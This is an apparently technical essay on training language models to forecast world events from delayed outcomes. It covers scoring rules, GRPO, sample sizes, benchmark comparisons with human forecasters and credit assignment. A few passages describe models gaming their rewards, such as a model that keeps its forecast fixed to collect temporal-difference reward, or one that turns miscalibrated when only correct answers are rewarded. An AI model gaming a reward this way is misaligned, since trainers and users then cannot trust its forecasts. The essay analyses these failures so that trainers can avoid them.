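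The forecast appears only in the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so honest reporting gives the best expected score. The second term comes from the event's unpredictability, and no forecaster with the same information can avoid it. It is 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance and about 0.05 for one with a 95% chance. This makes Brier scores from different sets of questions hard to compare, since a mediocre forecaster can look excellent on questions with nearly certain answers.

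For the log score, the average reward and its slope are

*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

and (*q* − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

The slope is positive when *p* is below *q* and negative when it is above, so the reward again peaks at the honest forecast. Both arguments require *q* to be fixed, so they fail if the forecast can change the chance of the event.

The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, even for an extreme mistake, but the log score has no lower limit. A forecast of 0.1% for an event that then happens scores −6.9, and a forecast of zero scores minus infinity. In Future-as-Label, Turtel and colleagues rewarded the model with the log score and limited every forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

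The forecasting company Mantic preferred the Brier score in its own experiment, described in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026). Training was more stable with it, possibly because a bounded reward makes the updates less erratic. Suppose a group of four rollouts produces forecasts of 90%, 70%, 60% and 0.1%, and the event happens. Under the log score, the gap in reward between 90% and 60% is 0.4, while the gap between 60% and 0.1% is 6.4, so the one bad rollout almost entirely determines the update. Under the Brier score, the same gaps are 0.15 and 0.84.

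A drawback of the Brier score is that it barely penalizes errors about rare events. Suppose a drug has a 1% chance of causing a serious side effect and the model says 0.1%. The average Brier penalty for this error is about 0.00008, less than a hundredth of the penalty for saying 80% when the truth is 70%. Under the log score, the penalty for the drug error is about half the penalty for the other error. A trainer who mainly wants good forecasts of unlikely disasters therefore has a reason to accept the log score's instability.

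### From scores to updates

In GRPO, the weight of each rollout in the update is called its advantage: its reward minus the average for its group.

In an invented example, four rollouts assign one claim probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the trainer uses the Brier score. If the event happens, their rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.16 and −0.36, which average −0.155. The 0.9 rollout therefore has an advantage of +0.145. The table gives the other values, along with the average advantage if the event's true chance is 0.7.

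| Forecast | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.145 | −0.355 | −0.005 |
| 0.7 | +0.065 | −0.035 | +0.035 |
| 0.6 | −0.005 | +0.095 | +0.025 |
| 0.4 | −0.205 | +0.295 | −0.055 |

The honest forecast of 0.7 scores best only on average over many claims, never on a single outcome. If the event happens, the highest forecast scores best, and if it doesn't, the lowest does. If the trainer updated the model on this one claim, there would be a 70% chance of reinforcing the exaggerated high forecast most. Sampling 400 rollouts instead of four wouldn't help, because they would all be scored against the same outcome.

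Subtracting the group average removes some noise. A surprising outcome lowers the rewards of all four rollouts, and the subtraction leaves only the differences between them. The model still learns nothing from a group of tied rollouts, but Mantic and Thinking Machines point out that ties are rare with the Brier score because almost any difference in probability changes the reward. This let them use fairly small groups of eight.

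Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, found that this encourages overconfidence because it shrinks the large penalties a model should receive for rare, confident mistakes.

In the example above, the standard deviation of the four rewards is about 0.13 if the event happens and 0.24 if it doesn't, so dividing by it gives relatively less weight to the cases where the event doesn't happen. The average advantages become +0.33 for the forecast of 0.9, +0.31 for 0.7, +0.09 for 0.6 and −0.73 for 0.4. The exaggerated forecast now does best even on average, so the advantage used for the update is not a proper scoring rule, even though the Brier score is.

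Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts from an early version of their model trained with the division were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One rollout gave a probability of zero that President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, though its reasoning described this only as extremely unlikely. Without the division, 7.9% of forecasts were this extreme, but the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or produced gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for both, and for answers without an explanation. With these penalties and a larger training set, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme, and gibberish was less common but still occurred.

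### How many claims it takes

Since one outcome misleads, it is worth working out how many are enough. Take two forecasters, one who always says 70% and one who always says 80%, and give them claims with a true chance of 70%. When a claim comes true, the bolder forecaster's Brier penalty is lower by 0.05 (0.04 against 0.09). When it doesn't, the bolder forecaster's penalty is higher by 0.15 (0.64 against 0.49). The honest forecaster's average lead per claim is

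0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01.

This lead is small compared with its variation from claim to claim, which has a standard deviation of about 0.092. Over *n* independent claims, the standard error of the average lead is 0.092/√*n*. A lead of 0.01 therefore reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, at about 320 claims.

Even then, a test would miss the difference about half the time, because the observed lead is as likely to fall below 0.01 as above it. Detecting it 80% of the time (80% power) requires the lead to be about 2.8 standard errors, which takes about 660 claims.

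So many claims are needed because the two forecasters tie when exactly 75% of the claims come true. If more than 75% come true by luck, the exaggerator scores better. The probability of this is 70% after one claim, 24% after 20 claims and about 11% after 100. Larger errors can be detected with fewer claims. A forecaster who says 90% instead of 80% is twice as far from the true probability, and about 80 claims are enough for the gap in scores to reach 1.96 standard errors.

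All of these figures assume independent claims, which real claims often aren't. Ten trials of similar drugs may succeed or fail together because the drugs depend on the same theory of the disease. If a trainer has groups of *m* claims and the outcomes within each group have a correlation of *r*, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2 (both invented), the trainer needs 2.8 times as many claims, or about 1,850 instead of 660. If the outcomes in each group always agree, each group counts as one claim and the trainer needs 6,600.

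A weak correlation across the whole set is worse. Suppose every pair of claims has a correlation of 0.02, perhaps because one economic shock touched all of them. By the same formula, the set can never count for more than 50 independent claims, however large it is. Adding questions from the same few months won't fix this, so the trainer needs outcomes from different periods. This is difficult for replay, which has only a short window of clean events.

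Each update in a training run can be slightly wrong as long as the errors cancel over time, so the run doesn't have to pass a significance test. The errors cancel only if the claims are varied enough. A few dozen outcomes from an unusually good year for drug trials could easily teach a model to be too optimistic about the next year's trials.

### What training on outcomes has achieved

Four studies have trained language models on thousands of resolved claims and then tested them on others. Two are by Turtel's group and one is by Mantic. In the fourth, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster, an eight-billion-parameter model, mainly on questions with short written answers instead of yes or no. All four used replay, and all left out the division by the standard deviation in their main models.

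| Study | Model | Training questions | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 10,000 from Polymarket, 100,000 generated | Brier | Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 on 1,265 Polymarket questions |
| Turtel and colleagues, Future-as-Label | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated | Log | Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 Metaculus questions |
| Mantic and Thinking Machines | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 generated | Brier | Metaculus score from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better) |
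| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | About 52,000 from news, 2,000 from Metaculus | Brier plus accuracy | Better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b on 302 news questions |

The improvement in Future-as-Label looks the largest, but its model forecast poorly before training. The untrained model's average log score was −0.721, worse than the −0.693 it would have earned by giving every question a 50% probability. Its stated probabilities were off by an average of about 22 percentage points, and training cut this to about 10.

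Much of the gain may therefore come from correcting poor calibration. Turtel and colleagues showed that two easier methods achieve less. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered its Brier score only to 0.239, and a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211, compared with 0.179 for the trained model. They didn't compare training with simply moving all of the untrained model's forecasts towards 50%, which would have shown how much of the gain came from better calibration alone.

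Chandak and colleagues' models gave more correct answers after training, which better calibration can't explain. On a question such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, a model has to supply a name as well as a probability, and changing the probability doesn't change the name. The share of correct answers rose by 25 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, but that model had no earlier reinforcement learning, so some of the gain could reflect better reasoning in general.

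Chandak and colleagues chose questions with written answers to make lucky guesses rarer, since a model will seldom name the right prime minister by chance. But models trained only on these questions got no better at yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they included both kinds in the final training set.

A question with a written answer also needs a different reward. If the model states its answer with confidence *c*, one version of the Brier score gives 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. This is a proper scoring rule, but it gives the model little reason to attempt hard questions. If the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right and it reports 5% confidence, its average reward is 0.0025, compared with zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model that Chandak and colleagues trained on this reward gave that kind of answer about 40% of the time.

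Adding one point for a right answer fixed this. It raised the average reward for the same 5% guess to 0.0525 and cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly. By contrast, rewarding only right answers gives the model no reason to state honest confidence, and calibration became so bad that the model would have scored higher by stating a confidence of zero every time.

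Training also works better when the model has good evidence. Before training began, Mantic's research agents collected information on each question and put it in the prompt. The model then used special tools to describe possible scenarios and their timing, and the system computed a probability from these descriptions. Mantic and Thinking Machines report that training added about seven points to the Metaculus score when the model had the research and tools, but only three when it didn't. The model trained without them never scored as high as the untrained model that had them.

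The Metaculus score is a rescaled log score on which a 50% forecast earns 0 and full confidence in the correct outcome earns 100. A rise from 38.6 to 45.8 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to what happened rose from about 65% to 69%. This moved the model from below all the leading general models in the comparison to slightly above the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro. Forecasting 18.8% on every question, the share of yes answers in an earlier tournament, would have scored 22.3.

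This test may leak information, because the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025 and the test questions came from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The test questions were new to the model, but it may have learned about related events from the same months or later. The effect is probably small because each outcome carries little information. Chandak and colleagues guarded against this more carefully by training on events up to April 2025 and testing on events from May to August, drawn from different news outlets.

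Turtel and colleagues also separated training and test questions by date in their 2025 study. They scored 0.190 by combining seven forecasts for each question, which was significantly better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's o1, a much larger model that was among the leaders at the time. A single forecast from another of their trained models scored 0.192, but its advantage over o1 was not quite significant even with 1,265 questions. Both of the study's scores were well behind the 0.151 of Polymarket's prices.

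A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still provide information that the market price lacks. Turtel and colleagues tested this by simulating a one-share bet on every question, buying whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast. Bets based on the combined forecasts made a profit of $52, compared with $39 for o1. The simulation charged one cent a share for costs and assumed that every order went through near the last quoted price, which is optimistic for markets with little trading. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a similar pattern for a system that searches for news and adjusts its forecasts statistically. The system's forecasts were less accurate than the prices in busy markets, but an average of the two was more accurate than the prices alone.

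Turtel and colleagues trained on each question once, in date order. They warn that repeating questions leads to severe overfitting, where the model memorises outcomes instead of learning to forecast. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order. This is compatible with the warning about repetition, since shuffling questions doesn't repeat them.

### AI and the best human forecasters in late 2026

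The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on questions typical of forecasting tournaments. The newest evidence is *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots (automated forecasting systems). In the summer tournament, the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935).

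The bots have improved abruptly. Their average score against the professionals, where zero is a tie, fell from −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 to −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

These contests have the sample-size problem described above. The spring tournament compared the teams on 99 questions, and Metaculus gives a 95% interval for the bots' score from −4.87 to +2.37. With that much variation, it would take about 800 questions for a true gap of 1.25 points to reach 1.96 standard errors. The summer result implies a standard error of roughly three points, so either team could be several points better. The tournaments still show that the large gap of 2025 is gone.

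Results from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, point the same way. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in predicting world events. A system from Cassi AI became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms.

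The Institute acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. It last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human predictions stay fixed while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where bots and professionals forecast the same new questions and the bots can't see the professionals' answers.

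In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) raises a different problem with ForecastBench's market questions: forecasters receive the current market price. By 11 August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both came close to beating it, so their similar scores may partly reflect skill at judging when to leave the price alone.

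Bots also rank near the top in open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot called laertes led the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup on 20 August and that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treated parity on traditional questions as settled and estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised systems. Alexander lists other kinds of question as still open, including conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

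Forecasts over long horizons are less well tested. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. The spring questions in the Metaculus tournament all resolved within about five months. Parity on such questions is little evidence of parity on longer-horizon ones, such as the outcome of a drug trial that reports in nineteen months.

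Parity also doesn't show that training on outcomes works, because many of the strongest systems reached it in other ways. The Forecasting Research Institute describes Cassi's system as breaking a question into smaller ones, searching for current information and combining forecasts from several models. Mantic's system beat most of the professional forecasters in the Fall 2025 Metaculus Cup without special training of its model. One exception is Torchcast, whose three entries led ForecastBench's preliminary rankings in July. It uses models it trained itself alongside commercial ones. Another is Lightning Rod, the company behind both of Turtel's studies, which claims a place near the top in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026).

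*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the Metaculus tournaments and related research, treats claims of superhuman forecasting from replayed questions as inconclusive because many of those tests have leakage problems. The four training studies also rely on replay, but their main claim is the more modest one that a model forecasts better after training than before. Most of that improvement would hold up if a leak helped both versions equally, but not if training taught the model to exploit the leak.

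## Assigning credit across a long delay

Credit assignment means working out which steps or decisions deserve the reward. It is harder when the trainer has to wait for an outcome than in replay, where the reward is ready as soon as the model has answered. A single score covers a rollout with many steps of reasoning, some good and some bad. A model working for months makes many decisions before it learns the result, and it may have made the important ones early on. If training continues during the wait, the model that receives the reward also differs from the one that made the forecast.

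### Steps within one forecast

Suppose a rollout on the drug trial starts from the success rate of similar drugs, misreads the number of patients in the earlier trial, notices that the company has doubled the dose, and predicts an 80% chance of success. Suppose the trial then succeeds. GRPO computes one advantage for the whole rollout and applies it to every word, so the update reinforces the misreading along with the rest. This does little lasting harm if misreadings appear more often in rollouts that score badly, because the effects average out over many claims. But this may take many claims, and each one requires a wait before it can be checked.

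*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyses a bad case in which a task has *n* parts, the model solves each with probability *p*, and it earns a reward only if it solves them all. The update's signal-to-noise ratio then shrinks in proportion to *p*^(*n*/2). With *p* = 0.9, going from 10 parts to 50 makes the ratio about eight times smaller. Fu and colleagues instead reward partial progress. A language model extracts the intermediate results from a known solution, and each stretch of a rollout is rewarded for the new results it reaches. On very hard maths problems, the model learned with these rewards but not with rewards for the final answer.

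In forecasting, every probability earns some score rather than all or nothing, so the exponential decline doesn't apply directly. The remedy doesn't either, because nobody has a model solution for the drug trial. Even in 2028, the company's announcement will not show how a forecaster should have reasoned from the evidence of 2026.

Trainers could instead have people grade every step, a form of process supervision. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two approaches in mathematics by training models to pick the best of 500 solutions. Models trained on graded steps picked better than those trained on outcomes, whatever the amount of data. But Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under an assumption about coverage, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

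Their method starts from *N* stored rollouts of *H* steps each, with only a total reward for each rollout. It looks for a function that gives every step its own reward, such that the steps' rewards add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible. An ordinary algorithm for process supervision can then train on these inferred rewards. For any new policy, the gap between its true average reward and its average inferred reward is at most a constant times

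*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* log(|*R*|/δ) / *N*).

Here |*R*| is the number of reward functions under consideration, δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and *C* measures coverage. With everything else fixed, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many rollouts to keep the same bound. This growth is steep, but far slower than exponential.

*C* is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the policy that produced the data did. If the new policy takes actions that the old one never took, *C* is infinite and the guarantee is useless. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the old policy chose at random, and the new one always takes the first option. If earlier choices don't affect later situations, each choice is twice as common under the new policy, so *C* is 2, even though the complete sequence of choices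 is about a million times as common. Earlier arguments seemed to require coverage of complete sequences, but Jia and colleagues show that coverage of single steps is enough.

This result may be less useful for language models than it seems. A language model's "situation" is normally all the text so far, and only one sequence of steps leads to each text. Covering single steps therefore amounts to covering complete sequences, unless the trainer can treat different texts as equivalent. The theorem also assumes that the total is an exact sum of fixed step rewards, but the outcome of a drug trial depends partly on luck.

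Polynomial factors can also be large in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, estimates that process supervision needs about 6.7 times fewer examples for a chain of 20 steps, and 21.7 times fewer for a chain of 100. These estimates are compatible with the theorem, but for a trainer who waits nineteen months for each outcome, a factor of 6.7 could determine whether the method is usable.

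Jia and colleagues also prove that a trainer can reward each step by its advantage, which is how much the step raises the expected final score above the average from that point. Once the drug trial's results are in, the trainer can go back to the stored forecast, let the model finish it several times with and without the sentence about the doubled dose, and compare the scores. This takes computing time but no further waiting. The trainer still has to average over many claims, because a single outcome is as poor a guide to one sentence as to a whole forecast.

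### Decisions spread over months

A forecaster that follows the trial for a year also makes choices that affect its later work. In Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues let a model either carry notes from one forecast date to the next or start afresh each time. With notes, a good forecast in March may depend on something the model wrote in September, so training has to assign some of the reward to that earlier note. Starting afresh avoids this problem but discards the earlier work.

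Noise tends to grow with the number of decisions. GRPO compares every action in a rollout with the average result from the starting point. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Outcomes to Actions* that this average soon becomes a poor standard, because a model that has just made a successful search is much more likely to succeed than it was at the start. Their method pools actions with the same meaning, such as two wordings of one question, and compares the model's usual actions with those in successful attempts. The method made training on long tasks more stable.

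Bansal and colleagues built SMB Bench to test how well current models trace delayed effects by themselves. A model buys fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. It starts a new conversation every morning, with only the business records and its own notes to go on. In 12 of the 18 tasks, restaurants that receive incomplete deliveries order less in later weeks. Three weeks of 10% shortfalls reduce a restaurant's orders by two-thirds. The model can prevent this by switching on a rule that buys the missing items from local suppliers at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

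Bansal and colleagues tested 16 models in 859 scored runs. Only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which earned $6,412 a quarter. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $7,275, while Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra were almost level at $7,703 and $7,749. A scripted expert earned $10,795 using only information that was also available to the models.

The researchers read the notes and reasoning of nine models in the 323 quarters in which restaurants reacted to shortfalls. In 21.4% of these quarters, the model wrote down that orders were falling because of its own earlier shortfalls. It both wrote this down and protected all six restaurants within three mornings in only 3.7% of them. Grok 4.7 recorded the connection in 26 quarters and never acted on it in time. The 3.7% figure somewhat exaggerates the failure, because some models had switched on most of the protection early and had little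 left to respond to. But the models also neglected their own demand forecasts, stocking less than 60% of the forecast amount in 107 of the 136 cases where they wrote one down.

Gemini 4 Argon assigned credit well in one run. It protected two restaurants on Day 2. On Day 10 it found that their orders had held steady while orders at the other four had roughly halved, so it protected those four that morning. The two protected restaurants served as a control group, which a single chain of events doesn't provide.

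Bansal and colleagues used the simulator to create such comparisons for training. They took a business that a stronger model had been running, restored it to its state on a morning between Day 60 and Day 85, and had a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, finish the quarter four times. All four attempts shared the same past and the same later chance events, so differences in profit came from the decisions after the restart. An attempt received a reward of 1 if it made more profit than the stronger model's original run and 0 otherwise.

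After four updates, the trained model kept its commitments better. On a business it had never seen, it withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times a quarter, down from 5.8, and it lost more than $10,000 in one of 12 quarters, down from three. Its recognition that empty shelves hide demand barely changed (84.7% to 85.6%), so training mainly changed how it used knowledge it already had. Profit improved by $1,489 (standard error $1,133), which could be chance, and the model still lost $4,495 a quarter.

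Models that forecast have an advantage over models that act. As long as a forecast doesn't influence the trial, one result can be used to score every forecast the model might have made. A real wholesaler's accounts show only what followed from the orders it actually placed, and nobody can return the company to an earlier day to try different ones.

### Rewards that arrive after the model has changed

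Han and colleagues' one-day system could run 365 rounds in a year, each with forecasts from a model that has already learned from the previous day's results. If claims took a year to resolve, it could run only one such round a year. The trainer could still record new claims daily. At 500 a day, 182,500 claims would be outstanding after a year, and from then on 500 would resolve every day, as many as in the one-day system. But those rewards would be for forecasts made by a year-old version of the model. If an update taught the model a bad habit, the trainer wouldn't see the effect in the scores for another year.

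The late rewards also apply to the behaviour of an older version of the model. GRPO improves a model using samples of that model's own behaviour, and researchers call samples from an earlier version stale. If the trainer updates the model daily from 5 December 2026, the stored rollouts for the drug trial will be about 570 updates old by the deadline. Training on them may discourage mistakes that the model no longer makes, and they contain no examples of the mistakes it has started making since.

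The standard correction weights each sample by an importance ratio, which is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. If the old model used an argument in 10% of its rollouts and the current one would use it in 2%, the argument gets a weight of 0.2. A rollout's ratio is the product of the ratios of its tokens, the pieces of text that the model writes one at a time. If each token in a 1,000-token rollout has a ratio of 1.01, the rollout's ratio is about 21,000, and it could outweigh everything else in the update.

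Trainers therefore usually weight each token separately and limit the weights. Clipping moves a weight that falls outside a range, say 0.8 to 1.2, to the nearest end of the range. Masking drops the token from the update instead. Both keep training stable, but they weaken the correction for the tokens where the model has changed most.

*COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that weighting tokens isn't enough, because the estimated advantage of an early step also depends on how the old model continued the rollout. Suppose the old model chose a good approach but always got the arithmetic wrong. The approach looks bad in the stored data, even if the current model can do the arithmetic. *COPC* therefore corrects the advantages as well as the weights. It beat the best alternative by 2.03 points in mathematics with tools and 2.77 points in search, and its gains persisted with data 64 updates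 old. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) limits part of the correction to the opening stretch of each rollout, because the product of ratios drifts exponentially with length. It reports stable training at 50 updates.

Both methods are for asynchronous training, in which some machines generate rollouts while others update the model, and delays come from slow rollouts and queues. These experiments can't establish whether the corrections would still work at 570 updates, because that depends on how far those updates move the model. Some other tools for asynchronous training would be harmful in delayed verification. The method in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) rejects waiting rollouts in order of their staleness, which would discard the claims with the longest horizons.

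A trainer who wants to correct for staleness has to prepare when recording the claim, because the ratios require the old model's probabilities. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. To separate this discrepancy from staleness, the trainer needs the training software's probabilities under the old parameters, and should save either those probabilities or the parameters themselves.

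By 2028 the developer may have replaced the model, perhaps with one that divides text into different tokens, and then the ratios would have no clear meaning. A simpler approach is to keep the claim and discard the rollouts. When the company reports, the trainer gives the current model the original question with the evidence saved in December 2026, samples new rollouts and scores them immediately. The live claim becomes a replay with an unusually clean archive. Because every rollout in a replay comes from the current model, Turtel and colleagues could mix claims with different horizons in each batch. But leakage is again a risk, because the current model may have trained on later events.

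### Learning from the next forecast

Fresh rollouts solve the problem of staleness but don't make the first reward arrive sooner. Temporal-difference learning can provide an earlier training signal. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) explains it with a weatherman who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Conventional training compares each prediction with Saturday's weather, while a temporal-difference method compares it with the next day's prediction. If he says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the method raises his forecasts for days like Monday straight away. Tuesday's forecast can serve as a standard because it draws on another day of evidence.

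Suppose a model forecasts the drug trial once a quarter and the trial then succeeds in June 2028 (all numbers invented). Outcome training pulls each forecast towards 1, and the simplest temporal-difference method pulls it towards the next forecast:

| Date | Forecast | Error against the outcome | Error against the next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| September 2027 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
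| December 2027 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| March 2028 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The March forecast is the last one, so its target is the outcome. The last column adds up to 0.50, the whole error of the first forecast, because the distance from a forecast to the outcome is the sum of all the later changes. The June forecast gets its first correction in September instead of a year later. If the model is updated daily, it will have changed about 90 times before that correction arrives, instead of 365.

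The next forecast is also a less noisy target than the outcome. Suppose an honest forecast of 50% will move to either 45% or 55% in the next quarter, with equal probability. Both the next forecast and the outcome average 50%, so training on either leads to the same forecast in the long run. But the outcome, which is always 0 or 1, has a variance of 0.25, while the next forecast has a variance of 0.0025.

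Sutton illustrates this with a board game. A player reaches a position never seen before, then one that has led to a loss 90% of the time, and finally wins by luck. Outcome training gives the new position a high value because the player won, while temporal-difference training gives it a low value because it led to a position that usually loses.

He also ran an experiment on a random walk along a row of seven positions, in which the learner estimated the chance of finishing at the right-hand end. He used 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learners went through each set repeatedly, the pure temporal-difference method made the smallest errors and outcome training the largest. When they saw each set only once, a mixture of the two did best, because the pure method carries information about the outcome back only one step at a time.

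A number λ between 0 and 1 controls the mixture. A change between two forecasts also corrects earlier forecasts, but the correction shrinks by a factor of λ for each step back. In the drug example with λ = 0.5, the total correction to the June forecast is

0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.125 × 0.10 ≈ 0.19.

With λ = 0 it is 0.05, and with λ = 1 it is 0.50, the same as in outcome training.

The drawback of the early signal is that the model learns partly from its own mistaken forecasts. A model that says 80% every quarter, whatever the evidence, has no error until the result arrives, and in the pure method the result corrects only the last forecast. If the trainer rewards closeness to the next forecast and lets the model keep notes, the model can collect most of that reward by never changing its forecast. Sutton proves that a simple version of the method converges to the right predictions,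 but the proof covers only linear predictors and processes in which the next state depends only on the current one, which excludes language models and drug trials.

Later forecasts can also be worse than earlier ones. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave small versions of DeepSeek R1 either the latest news item on a question or the whole sequence so far. Forecasts made with the whole sequence were not consistently better, and the models often changed their forecasts over minor news when human forecasters did not. Today's leading models may well do better, but before using later forecasts to correct earlier ones, a trainer should check on a set of resolved claims that forecasts improve as the deadline approaches.

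Sutton describes a subtler failure, in which a position usually leads to defeat but always leads to victory when a particular position comes before it. The same can happen with clinical trials. A delay is usually bad news, but some trials end only after a fixed number of patients have died, so a delay may mean that patients are living longer. If the model's forecast accounts for the delay but not the trial's design, it will be too low, and training earlier forecasts toward it will lower ones that were right.

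### Biomarkers, prices and other interim signals

Events in the world can also provide a provisional reward before the outcome is known. Medicine has long used such interim signals, called surrogate endpoints. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* explains that since 1992, US regulators have been able to approve a drug early based on measures such as laboratory tests or scans, if these are reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients.

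*An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) examined 392 US approvals of cancer drugs. Regulators had based 78% of them on surrogates such as tumour shrinkage. Researchers later tested 147 of these for an effect on survival, and 74% had shown no benefit. Some of those drugs may still prolong life, because the paper counted a benefit only if the data were mature and statistically significant. But a surrogate can clearly mislead, since tumour shrinkage, for example, doesn't capture deaths from side effects. *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review* gives the example of olaparib, which won early approval for a type of ovarian cancer because it shrank tumours. A larger trial then found a negative effect on survival, and the company withdrew the drug for that use.

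Combining several early signals may help. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) use older data to learn how a set of early measurements predicts the final outcome, then apply that formula to people whose final outcome is still unknown. They tested this on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, using data from three other places to learn the formula. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare gave an estimate close to the true effect over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of an estimate made directly from the nine-year outcomes.

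The index requires a sound comparison between people inside and outside the programme, and it also depends on two assumptions. The early measurements must capture every route by which the programme affects the outcome, and they must predict the outcome equally well in the old and new data. Smaller school classes, for instance, might raise later earnings through social skills that test scores don't measure.

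The first assumption has a counterpart in training. If a trainer scores a forecast *p* against an index *s*, with the reward −(*p* − *s*)², the model maximizes its reward by predicting the index. That is harmless if the index reflects everything the model knows about the outcome. But if the model has noticed a risk of fatal side effects and the index contains only blood markers, the reward teaches it to ignore the risk.

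Technology companies report more success with short-run measures. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts, who mostly agreed that a product change rarely has short-run and long-run effects with opposite signs. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This is an easier test than the one for cancer drugs, because two months is short and the measure stays the same. Exceptions tend to involve quality. When Facebook switched off some of its filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

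An interim signal can also stop tracking the final outcome once a model trains on it. In SMB Bench, Bansal and colleagues first rewarded good restocking of individual items each day. The daily scores rose, but profit over 90 days fell because the items shared delivery fees and cash. A forecaster is less able to cause this kind of problem, since it can't change a patient's blood test result, but it will still learn any consistent difference between the signal and the outcome.

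Trainers can check an early signal against resolved claims before relying on it. A German standard described in *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* treats a surrogate as highly reliable only if the 95% interval for its correlation with the real outcome lies above 0.85, and as invalid if the interval lies below 0.70. Trainers also still have to give the final reward once the claim resolves. The equivalent step in accelerated drug approval is the confirmatory trial, and *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* reports that nearly half of the uses approved this way between 1992 and 2020 had no completed one.

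For the drug trial, a market price may be the easiest signal to get, since companies usually keep interim results secret. A price also has the advantage of estimating the claim itself. The trainer has to hide today's price from the model, which would otherwise copy it, because it is usually a good guess at next month's. The model can then learn much of what traders know, but until the company reports its results, it gets no reward for spotting a problem that traders overlook.

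## Correcting for claims that never resolve or resolve late

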